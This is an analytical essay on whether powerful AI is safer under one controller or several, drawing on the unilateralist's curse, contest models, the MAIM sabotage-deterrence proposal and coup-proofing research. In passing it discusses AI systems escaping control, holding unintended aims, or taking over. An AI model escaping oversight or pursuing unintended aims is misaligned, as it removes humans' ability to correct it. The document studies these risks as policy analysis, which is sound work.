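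Bostrom's remedies could be dangerous too. He thinks the world would need much stronger global governance and preventive policing to be safe from every such technology, and for some inventions that policing means real-time surveillance of everyone. Such surveillance would be useful to the kind of ruler Forethought worries about. Partial measures would concentrate less power. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine.

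Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also warns that extreme cases make bad policy, as they make bad law. Hanson is right that a thought experiment gives no evidence about any actual technology. But the absence of a trend is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because one invention can abruptly increase destructive power, as the atomic bomb did in 1945.

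For AI, the argument depends on how quickly others can copy the leaders. AI Impacts pointed out that small teams tend to reproduce large organisations' results soon afterwards with far fewer resources, and that a safe AGI built first might not be able to protect people from an unsafe one built soon after. The lags of 4 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models fit the claim about copying, but they are not evidence about whether a safe AGI could defend against an unsafe one.

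### Careful holders who misjudge

Many separate holders can cause a disaster even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. The most optimistic country therefore decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates of a plan's value is usually too high.

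In their model, an action has a true value V, the same whoever takes it. Each of N agents, none of them selfish or biased, estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose V is −1, so that the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent then acts wrongly only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If p is each agent's chance of acting wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

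If the five agents held a majority vote and respected the result, the harmful action would go ahead only about 3% of the time. Agents who can't communicate can also reduce the risk by setting a higher threshold for acting. When the true value V varies with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best policy for each of four agents is to act only if its estimate exceeds 1. If V is −1, this cuts the chance of a wrongful action from about 50% to about 9%, but the higher threshold also makes the group miss some beneficial actions.

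Releasing the weights of a dangerous AI system seems to fit the paper's model well, although the paper predates such releases. Several developers may have equally strong systems, and each may sincerely weigh the benefits of openness against the risk of misuse, but only one has to release its weights for such a system to become public, and nobody can undo the release.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many people in history did good by defying everyone around them, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the people with access to them. They suggest that pressures towards conformity may have been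 so strong that the curse sometimes did good by offsetting them.

But most of these heroes don't fit the model, in which everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share an aim. Semmelweis fits better, but if he had been wrong about washing hands, other doctors could have stopped doing it. Stanislav Petrov, also on the list, was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. His good deed was a refusal, and a rule that requires several people to agree before a launch gives more people the chance to refuse. The objection is a good reason to leave most research and speech alone, but it is much weaker where a mistake would be enormous and permanent.

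### The arithmetic of separate and joint control

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N also covers deliberate misuse, if p is each holder's chance of misusing the system over some period. At 1% each, the chance of at least one misuse is 9.6% with ten holders and 63% with a hundred. The risk also accumulates over time, so ten holders who each have a 1% chance per year reach 63% after ten years.

Joint control lowers the risk because one bad decision is no longer enough to cause harm. Suppose five parties each have an independent 5% chance of backing some harmful act. The act happens in 22.6% of cases if any one of them can carry it out alone, but in only about 0.1% if three have to agree. A sole controller with the same 5% chance would carry it out in 5% of cases, so five controllers can be much more dangerous than one if they hold separate copies, or much safer if they share a single system.

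Requiring more consent also blocks good decisions. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member can stop everyone else. Their main example is the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose an AI-designed cyberattack is spreading and five governments must decide whether to use their shared model against it. If each independently has a 90% chance of supporting this, at least three will agree 99% of the time, but all five only 59%.

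These results assume that the parties judge independently, which real parties rarely do. The last two columns of the table show what happens if, half the time, all five follow the same adviser and therefore make the same choice. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for any real group.

| Who has to agree | Harmful act, independent | Defensive act, independent | Harmful act, shared adviser half the time | Defensive act, shared adviser half the time |
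|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 22.6% | over 99.9% | 13.8% | 95.0% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 99.1% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 91.9% | 2.5% | 90.9% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 59.0% | 2.5% | 74.5% |

The shared adviser makes separate control somewhat safer, because the parties make fewer separate mistakes, but it raises the risk under a three-of-five rule more than twentyfold. Giving every party a veto, by requiring five votes instead of three, then lowers the chance of the harmful act only from 2.6% to 2.5%, while the chance of the defensive act falls from 94.6% to 74.5%.

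Bostrom and colleagues say that majority voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one religious guru, so a vote of the whole population mostly counts the guru's opinion many times. A council of governments that all consulted the same AI model would have this problem even if the governments distrusted one another.

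Collusion has a similar effect. If one of the five parties secretly controls two of the others, it has a majority, and the chance of the harmful act rises from 0.1% back to 5%, the same as with a sole controller. An extra veto does help here, because the two honest parties could still refuse.

A vote also has to bind the voters. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that agree to vote on a geoengineering project, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the outcome and so loses nothing by voting. As long as each party has its own copy of a system, joint control depends on every party keeping its promise. A shared system that can't run without several parties' approval would be more reliable, provided that nobody could get around that requirement.

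Letting only the parties that have a technology vote on its use may favour recklessness, since those that considered it too dangerous may never have developed it. It may also leave millions of people who would suffer from a mistake without a vote.

### One Western project or several

These arguments conflict most directly over whether the West should merge its AGI efforts into one project. Forethought compared the effects on racing, power and security, and tentatively concluded that it should not.

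Competition between Western companies gives them a reason to neglect safety, and a merger would end that competition. But teams inside one project can race too, and regulation might slow several companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

A merger could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling all the chips might lengthen it, and the United States could use the extra time to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But bureaucracy might slow the project from the start, and China might respond by pooling its own resources. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

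Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, so other people would have weaker AI. It would also probably be closer to the government, since several companies would have to share the president's attention. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, with courts and legislators overseeing it. But these protections would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a powerful project could drop them.

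Merging AI projects would help security in some ways, because thieves would have fewer places to attack and a big project could afford better guards. If thieves have a 20% chance of stealing the weights from one well-guarded project, three separate projects are equally secure overall only if the chance of theft from each is about 7%. However, a single project would attract more determined attacks, and it might have so many staff and buildings that it was harder to protect than several small ones. Forethought expects that the US government could secure several projects well enough, but says it has no special expertise in this.

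Critics reply that Forethought doesn't account for how the risk grows with the number of projects. Each project that builds an AGI draws a ball from Bostrom's urn, and some of the balls are systems that nobody can control. If each project has a 5% chance of drawing one, the chance that at least one project does so is 14% with three projects and 23% with five, even if they don't race. Racing raises the risk further, because hurried developers build more dangerous systems and build them more often. The critics also think that attack is easier than defence, so a safe AGI built three months earlier might not offer much protection against a dangerous one.

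This argument is serious, but it counts only the projects that fail. Suppose each of five projects independently has a 40% chance of learning how to build AGI safely. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and the chance that at least one fails is 99%. If one success can rescue everyone, for example because the successful project shares its method or uses its AI to contain the others' systems, five projects are much better than one. If one failure can ruin everyone, five are much worse. The probabilities alone therefore don't show whether more projects are safer.

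The number of projects is also a poor measure of how many times control could be lost. A sole project that trained ten generations of models, each with a 5% chance of escaping control, would have a 40% chance of at least one escape. It could stop after a warning without worrying that a Western rival would continue, but this advantage matters little if it feels it has to beat China. The risks of different projects are also not independent. If all five companies use similar training methods that share a hidden flaw, a sole project might fail for the same reason they would.

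Forethought says its view would shift towards a merger if several projects were impossible to secure, if regulation couldn't slow racing among Western projects, or if China turned out to be unable to respond. It would also shift if AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technologies were much more likely than Forethought thinks. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, lower than many others' estimates, and it hadn't modelled how that estimate affects its comparison of one project with several. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still want one project.

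People also disagree about how bad the outcomes are. One participant in an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* said that if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, we have to be careful about measures that prevent a human takeover but might make an AI takeover more likely. Some measures would help with both. For example, governments that fear coups might require more audits, which could also find AI systems with aims that nobody intended.

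### How much harm one holder can do, and whether others can defend

None of these works puts both dangers into one formula, but a rough one follows from their arguments. Suppose a sole controller would misuse its AI with probability q, and each of N separate holders would do so with probability p. When there are several holders, the others can prevent some of the damage, so that only a share s gets through. If an unopposed misuse would be equally bad in either case, separate control has the lower expected damage when

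N × p × s < q.

Suppose ten holders each control a powerful AI, and each is as likely to misuse it as a sole controller would be. Separate control is then safer only if defenders prevent more than 90% of the damage. But a sole controller may be more tempted to misuse AI, because nobody could stop or punish it. If it were five times as likely to do so as each of the ten, preventing just over half of the damage would be enough. The formula leaves out how long the damage lasts, which matters a great deal if one outcome is a bad decade and the other is a permanent dictatorship or extinction.

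The share of attacks that get through probably differs greatly between kinds of harm. Other holders of powerful AI can defend against a coup by inspecting the plotter's systems, warning the public and protecting the army's computers, as long as their AI is about as capable as the plotter's. A second laboratory with an equally good model can't recall a deadly virus once it is released. It could help design a vaccine, but the virus would keep spreading while factories made the vaccine and people received it. Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. A defender with early access to a model can fix flaws before attackers find them, but the fixes only protect computers whose owners install them.

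The first few rivals probably provide most of the protection against a coup. With three frontier developers instead of one, rivals can check each developer's systems. Going from three to a hundred adds much less protection, while the expected number of misuses keeps growing in proportion to the number of holders. This suggests that separate control of the most dangerous capabilities is safest with a few holders of similar strength. That conclusion assumes the holders can coexist peacefully, but holders strong enough to stop one another's coups are also strong enough to fight a war.

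## When armed rivals can coexist without a common ruler

States have no police force above them, yet most are at peace with their neighbours most of the time. If several governments each controlled powerful AI, peace between them would have to rest on something similar. (Companies are in a different position as long as a government can still enforce its laws against them.)

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied when such arrangements last. By anarchy he means an arrangement in which contenders take resources and hold on to them by their own efforts, with no higher authority to restrain them. He argues that it can be orderly but is fragile, and may give way to a hierarchy or to what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources. In the 2009 book version, the examples of anarchy include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim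 jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Fish in the open sea are an example of amorphy, because their food moves around too much to be worth defending.

### How fighting effort turns into resources

Each contender in the model has some resources, such as land, and divides them between producing and fighting. Fighting lets it take resources from others or keep its own. A contest function then converts everyone's fighting effort into shares of the total. If two contenders make efforts F₁ and F₂, the first one's share is

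F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m).

The exponent m is the decisiveness of fighting, meaning how strongly an advantage in effort translates into an advantage in resources won. A contender that fights twice as hard as its rival gets 59% of the resources if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 89% if m is 3. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, uses the same formula for the probability of winning a single prize. As m approaches zero, effort stops affecting the odds, and as m grows without limit, the contender that makes the greater effort becomes certain to win.

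Hirshleifer argues that anarchy can last only if fighting is not too decisive and every contender's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

For evenly matched contenders, "low enough" means that m is below 1, because a contender that gains land can support a bigger army in the next round. Suppose two contenders spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, but one starts with 10% more land. After each round, the ratio of their holdings is the old ratio raised to the power m. If m is 0.5, the 10% lead shrinks to 4.9%, then 2.4%, and soon disappears. If m is 1.5, it grows to 15%, then 24%, and after ten rounds the leader has about 240 times as much land as its rival.

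### How much the rivals spend on fighting

We can also work out what fraction f of its resources each contender will spend on fighting. A contender's fighting effort is its own fraction times the resources it holds. Once two contenders' holdings have settled down, their ratio r must satisfy r = ((f₁/f₂) × r)^m, which gives

r = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m)).

So if a contender raises its fraction by 1%, its holdings relative to a rival's grow by about 1% when m is 0.5 and by about 9% when m is 0.9. Its share of the total grows by only (N − 1)/N times as much, where N is the number of contenders, because the total includes its own holdings.

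A contender's income is what it produces with the resources it doesn't spend on fighting, so it wants to maximise (1 − f) times its holdings. At the best choice, the proportional gain in holdings from fighting slightly harder exactly offsets the proportional loss of production:

f/(1 − f) = (m/(1 − m)) × (N − 1)/N.

Solving for f gives

f = m(N − 1)/(N − m).

If the contenders divide a fixed amount of resources R, each has an income of R(1 − m)/(N − m). The table uses R = 100.

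| Decisiveness (m) | Contenders (N) | Share spent on fighting | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 44% | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 82% | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 88% | 2.4 |

Decisiveness (m) affects fighting much more than the number of contenders does. In these cases, going from two contenders to five adds at most 11 percentage points to the share they spend on fighting, while raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 adds more than 40. That share never exceeds m, however many contenders there are.

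The number of contenders matters more for survival, because each contender's income falls as others join. If a contender needs an income of 5 to survive, up to ten can coexist when m is 0.5, but only two when m is 0.9. So when fighting is nearly decisive, two armed rivals might both survive, but adding a third might leave all three with too little income to survive.

These results depend on what the rivals are fighting over. In Hausken's (2005) *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, contenders fight over everything they have all produced, so each newcomer adds to the prize. With equal contenders and equal costs, his equations imply that the share spent on fighting is f = m(N − 1)/(1 + m(N − 1)), where N is the number of contenders and m is decisiveness. At m = 0.5, two contenders again spend 33% on fighting, but five spend 67%. With two contenders, increasing m to 0.9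 raises the share only to 47%, so the number of contenders matters more than decisiveness here.

Applying either economist's model to AI is an extrapolation. Governments competing for a limited supply of chips and electricity seem closer to Hirshleifer's contenders. If they could easily seize the goods that each other's AI produced, they would be closer to Hausken's, and adding more governments would be more dangerous.

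### What happened when people tried it

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested a related model on paid volunteers. In each of 30 rounds, ten players separately chose to be producers or predators, and the producers chose how much of their time to spend on defence. A parameter θ measured how effective predation was relative to defence. In equilibrium, the share of players who become predators and the share of time producers spend on defence both equal θ/(1 + θ). The experimenters set θ at 3.4, so theory predicted 77% for each. If predation had been half as effective as defence, the prediction would have been 33%.

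Behaviour stayed fairly close to the prediction, but the players had trouble coordinating. Producers often defended themselves too little, which tempted too many others to become predators. In one session, anarchy broke down completely a few times, when everyone became a predator and nobody produced anything to steal.

In other sessions, an eleventh player set the level of defence for all producers. The players then reached the predicted outcome of heavy defence and no predation much faster. By the model's payoff formula, a producer whose ruler demands 80% of its time for defence earns about four times as much as it would in the anarchic equilibrium. This is good evidence that a common ruler can solve a coordination problem. But the experimenters paid the ruler exactly what a producer earned, so the ruler gained nothing by plundering. People who fear concentrated control of AI don't expect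 the controller's interests to match everyone else's so closely.

### Why a rival might strike early

The contenders in these models adjust how hard they fight, but a cold peace can also end in a sudden attack. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave an influential explanation of why this happens. War destroys things, so there is normally some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one side is growing stronger and can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, which is called a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause the same problem in many kinds of conflict.

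An invented example shows why the speed of a shift in power matters. Two states dispute a territory that will yield 100 this year and 900 over all later years. A war would settle its ownership permanently and cost each side 50. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now, so it can expect 450 from attacking (half of 1,000, minus the cost). If it waits and its chance falls to 20%, it can expect only 130 from fighting later (a fifth of 900, minus the cost), and the rising state will have no reason to offer more. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's 100, waiting is worth only 230, so the declining state does better to attack now.

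Both sides would prefer war less than a deal that gave the declining state 100 now and 355 later. The declining state would receive 455 in total, and the rising state would keep 545 instead of the 450 it could expect from war. The deal fails because nobody can make the rising state hand over the 355 once it is strong. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45%, it could expect 355 from fighting later, so its threat of war would be enough to enforce the deal.

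Fast AI progress could compress many small shifts of this kind into one large one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Two governments that might have renegotiated every year for ten years would have one chance to reach a deal, and the weaker one would know its bargaining position was about to collapse.

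Nuclear weapons reduce the problem if they remain usable. A state that can still retaliate after any attack may lose influence by falling behind in AI, but it needn't fear conquest. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an AI advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly", which would put every rival at the leader's mercy. They suggest that AI might create one by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work. A state that only suspected a rival of pursuing such a breakthrough might have a reason to act before the rival achieved it.

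A strong motive for a preventive attack doesn't always lead to one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Yet neither country suffered such an attack while building its arsenal. These cases are somewhat reassuring, but American leaders had years to think and could expect to remain powerful after their rivals caught up.

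Slower progress would give AI rivals some of that time. Arrangements that made promises enforceable would too, for example by keeping some of the leader's chips where it couldn't use them without its rival's consent. Such an arrangement would have to start before the leader pulled far ahead.

### Does a small lead in AI compound?

The strongest reason to expect compounding is that AI can help build better AI. A country that was slightly ahead could use its models to speed up its research and pull further ahead. This could push m in the contest function above 1. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the first state to fully automate AI research might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely, even without an explosive increase in intelligence.

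Copying helps rivals catch up. The best open-weight models have stayed within months of the public frontier, and the lead among American companies has changed hands repeatedly, which wouldn't happen if every small lead quickly became permanent. This suggests that leads have not been very decisive so far, but the evidence covers only models that outsiders can test and copy.

A weaker party may also fight harder. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith report in *The Paradox of Power* (2008) that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they put relatively more effort into the conflict. The richer side gains ground only when decisiveness, the degree to which greater effort produces greater gains, is high enough. In AI, this would mean a lagging government spending a larger share of its budget than the leader does on catching up, or on stealing what it couldn't build.

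But this paradox can disappear when the prize is very large. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyse two equally skilled nations competing for an outside prize, with a decisiveness of 1. If the prize is worth 100 and the poorer nation has at least 25 to spend, both spend 25 and have equal chances, however rich the other nation is. If the poorer nation has only 6.25, it spends everything, while the richer nation spends 18.75 and wins 75% of the time. If a government thinks superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would be worth many times its present wealth, it is in the same position as the nation with 6.25 and may be willing to spend more than it has.

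### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Decisiveness is easy to confuse with the advantage of attack. A contest could be very decisive but favour the defender, so that a slightly stronger defence stops every attack. Two states with powerful AI would be safer in that contest than in one where a slightly stronger attacker always won.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI often favours attackers. Biology supports their view, because a virus can spread before a vaccine is ready, and they have a good case for critical infrastructure too. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave known software flaws open for years because they can't interrupt service, other equipment depends on the old software, or its developer has closed. An attacker could make digital thermostats switch on and off together until the power surges burned out transformers that take years to replace.

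Their argument is weaker for software in general. They accept that a frequently updated program such as the Chrome browser is more resilient. They recommend widely spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour attack and could cause catastrophic harm. Under that rule, a government might give every hospital an AI that repairs software but allow very few people to use one that designs viruses.

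The most important kind of attack for peace between states may be an attack on AI itself. If a state that is falling behind can easily ruin the leader's training run, and the leader can't prevent this, it can stop the leader without invading anyone. War is then less necessary, though states will be more tempted to sabotage each other's AI.

### Can rivals see each other's progress?

Even rivals who both prefer peace need some way to check on each other. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* proves that complete disarmament doesn't enforce itself, because if one nation spends nothing on fighting, the other can win almost the whole prize with a tiny effort. Each therefore has a reason to break the agreement. An unverified promise to stop developing dangerous AI has the same weakness.

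A government can use satellites to find its rival's large data centres. It has more trouble telling from outside whether the chips there are running a model for customers or training a dangerous new one, and a better training method might leave no visible trace.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a government needs only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service, to spy on most AI companies' projects. If they are right, rivals will rarely surprise each other. But spies who can read a laboratory's messages may also be able to steal its methods or weights. Easy espionage would then shrink the leads that make early strikes attractive, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities to more actors. Inspections that reveal what a data centre is doing, but not how, would be much better than having everyone spy.

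### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published the proposal. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power doesn't attack because the other could destroy it in return.

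Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. They have reason to do so because the state might dominate them if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Knowing that rivals would respond this way, no state should think the attempt worthwhile.

The attackers would have several options, in rising order of severity:

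1. They could spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. They could secretly sabotage a training run, for example by corrupting its data or making its chips fail more often.
3. They could openly use cyberattacks to delete code or disrupt cooling and power.
4. They could bomb the data centre or the power plants that supply it, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
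5. They could attack many data centres or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the superpowers, because attack is much easier than defence. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

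To keep the standoff safe, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that each state say clearly what it would treat as a threat and how it might respond. States should build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable. States should also let rivals inspect their projects, so that no state attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

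The comparison with nuclear deterrence is the weakest part of the proposal. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a judgement about where the rival's research is heading. If it acts too early, it may attack an ordinary civilian project. If it waits for certainty, the rival may already have copied the finished model elsewhere or used it to improve its defences. This recreates the commitment problem that MAIM is supposed to solve, because each side fears that its last chance to act is about to pass.

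Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, and an AI inspector might examine a rival's code and report only whether the project broke the rules. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Such inspections would make the standoff much safer, but rivals would have to agree on the rules and trust the inspector. That is much more cooperation than Hendrycks and colleagues say the default standoff needs. They claim it can work without long treaty negotiations as long as states recognise the situation they are in.

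Secrecy also makes deterrence by sabotage harder. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which helps attackers hide. But a laboratory that can't distinguish sabotage from a bug might not realise that a rival is trying to deter it, or might retaliate for an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that only the readiness to sabotage has to be public, not each act. That would preserve some deterrence, but it would make false accusations more likely, since every side would know that the others were prepared to sabotage it.

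Sabotage might also delay a rival for less time than the proposal requires. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what its researchers know, and a state can spread later training runs over more sites. The attacker might then have to strike a nuclear-armed rival repeatedly. Keeping data centres away from cities would reduce deaths, but the rival might still retaliate against targets other than data centres.

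Leaving projects open to sabotage also conflicts somewhat with protecting them from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong security to keep dangerous weights away from terrorists. A developer could in principle stop a criminal gang without being able to stop a major government, but the flaw that lets a foreign intelligence agency corrupt a model might let someone else steal it.

Like other forms of separate control, MAIM becomes more fragile as the number of powers grows. If each power has an independent 10% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 19% with two powers and 41% with five. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict dangerous AI to rational states and keep large numbers of chips away from extremists. This would limit the number of attackers but would not make the remaining states less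 likely to make mistakes.

For these reasons, MAIM seems more useful as pressure to negotiate than as a stable peace. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff shouldn't last for decades. They suggest a joint off-switch, which would let states halt a dangerous project without bombing it. This would put one decision under joint control while leaving the AI systems separate. The states would still have to decide how many of them must agree to use the switch. If any one state could use it, the most fearful could stop everyone's research, and if all had to agree, a state making a bid for dominance could block it.

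## Dividing armed force inside a state to prevent coups

Many rulers who fear a military coup set up a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, that takes no orders from the army's generals. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Rulers have tried it in dozens of countries, so there is unusually good evidence on what happens when someone deliberately divides a dangerous power inside one state.

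### How a second force could stop a coup

Most coups start with a small part of the armed forces. The other soldiers have to decide quickly whether to join, resist or stay in their barracks, and most would rather end up on the winning side. The political scientist Erica De Bruin writes in her 2020 book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* that plotters who have lined up enough support beforehand may not need to move any troops and can simply announce that they have taken power.

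A second armed force might make a coup harder by disrupting the plotters' coordination. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains, officers of a single army meet often, so plotters can pass off their meetings as routine. The commanders of an army and a presidential guard rarely meet, so plotters in the army may have to act without knowing what the guard will do, and hope that it declares its support once they have begun.

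The second force may also have its own reasons to resist a coup. Over time, a presidential guard develops interests that differ from the army's. After a successful coup, the new rulers might disband the guard, because the ousted president could use it to fight back. They couldn't credibly promise to keep it, which is the same commitment problem that can lead a declining state to attack a rising one. The guard may therefore resist a coup even if it doesn't much like the president.

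De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, compared these explanations using case studies of twelve failed and four successful coup attempts. She found that counterbalancing worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by creating obstacles to coordination.

Case studies of coup attempts could miss some of the coordination problems, because officers who give up on a plot never attempt a coup. But if many plots ended that way, countries with counterweights should have fewer attempts, and De Bruin found that they don't.

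### Coups fail more often but don't become rarer

To test this across countries, De Bruin needed to know which security forces could oppose an army. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record who supervised each force, who served in it, what equipment it had and where it was deployed (*6+1 Questions*, De Bruin, 2021). The resulting dataset covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 (*Mapping coercive institutions*, De Bruin, 2021).

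De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the regular army with other armed forces. Differences in the army's strength don't seem to explain this, since strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing and to coup success. But counterbalancing rulers didn't face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin attributes this rise to existing soldiers resenting the newcomers.

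An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a ruler without a counterweight has a 4% chance of facing a coup attempt in a given year, and half of all attempts succeed. The ruler then has a 2% chance of losing power to a coup. Now suppose creating a presidential guard raises the chance of an attempt the next year to 6% but lowers the share that succeed to a quarter. The chance of losing power falls to 1.5%, while the chance of a failed coup rises from 2% to 4.5%. The guard makes the ruler safer but makes fighting between soldiers more likely.

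Failed coups can also help rulers remove checks on their power. After the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdogan purged soldiers and civil servants, arrested political opponents and closed media organisations.

The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the type of force created. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk in the following year. She found no statistically significant increase after rulers created presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies fit this pattern only partly. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, while Mali's ruler created a popular militia and fell to a coup. But Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah also fell to a coup, and he had created a presidential guard. Splitting the data by type leaves fewer cases in each group, so the lack of a significant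 increase for guards and police is weak evidence that they don't raise the risk.

Counterweights also make a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war, although most attempts don't. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war. The higher risk makes sense if counterbalancing stops coups by giving an armed force a reason to fight, because sometimes that force will fight and neither side will win quickly.

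### The cost in civil war

Counterbalancing may also encourage rebellions that don't begin with a coup. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Jonathan Powell (2014) examined whether African states with more armed organisations were more likely to see a new civil conflict, defined as fighting between a government and an opponent that killed at least 25 people in a year. His data covered 49 states from 1970 to 2000, a total of 1,104 country-years (one country observed for one year each).

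His measure counts "effective" ground organisations, those that could plausibly deter a coup, so a navy without ground soldiers doesn't count. He controlled for democracy, income, population, mountains, oil exports, political instability, ethnic and religious divisions, recent conflict and coup attempts in the same year. The table gives his predictions with these factors held at their medians. The last column extends the predictions to ten years, assuming the same risk every year.

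| Effective armed organisations | Chance of a new civil conflict in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

These figures are less precise than they look. Powell's statistical model gives a coefficient of 0.549, which means that each additional organisation multiplies the odds of conflict by about 1.7. Powell calculated the standard error of this estimate in seven ways. One of them gives a 95% range for the multiplier of about 1.06 to 2.8, so the true effect could be barely noticeable or very large. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold in four of the seven calculations, and only at a looser 10% threshold in the other three.

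Some of the conflicts may also be coups that turned deadly. A coup that kills 25 people can count as a civil conflict, and Powell's predicted risk of conflict rises from 1.3% in a year without a coup attempt to 7.7% in a year with one. He controls for coup attempts, but this only removes their average effect. If counterweights make coups bloodier, as De Bruin's work suggests, his estimate of how counterweights affect civil conflict probably includes some of that bloodshed.

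Powell's main explanation is that rulers who fear coups weaken the regular army they need to fight rebels. One way is to make it hard for units to work together. Muammar Gaddafi frequently rotated and purged Libyan commanders and banned permanent division-level commands, so officers had to improvise them in the field during the war with Chad in the 1980s. Libya lost badly despite having much better weapons. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the air force accidentally bombed its own side's soldiers during fighting in Shaba province.

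The second force also takes money and equipment. Siaka Stevens, who ruled Sierra Leone for seventeen years, gave his Internal Security Unit Cuban advisers and modern weapons and eventually disarmed the regular army. Rulers may also choose loyal officers over competent ones. In Guinea, Sékou Touré appointed illiterate soldiers as commanding officers.

If a ruler has one excellent force, it can't protect him while it is fighting rebels in a distant province. Zaire's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, kept his best-trained units out of both the Shaba fighting and the First Congo War, which ended his rule.

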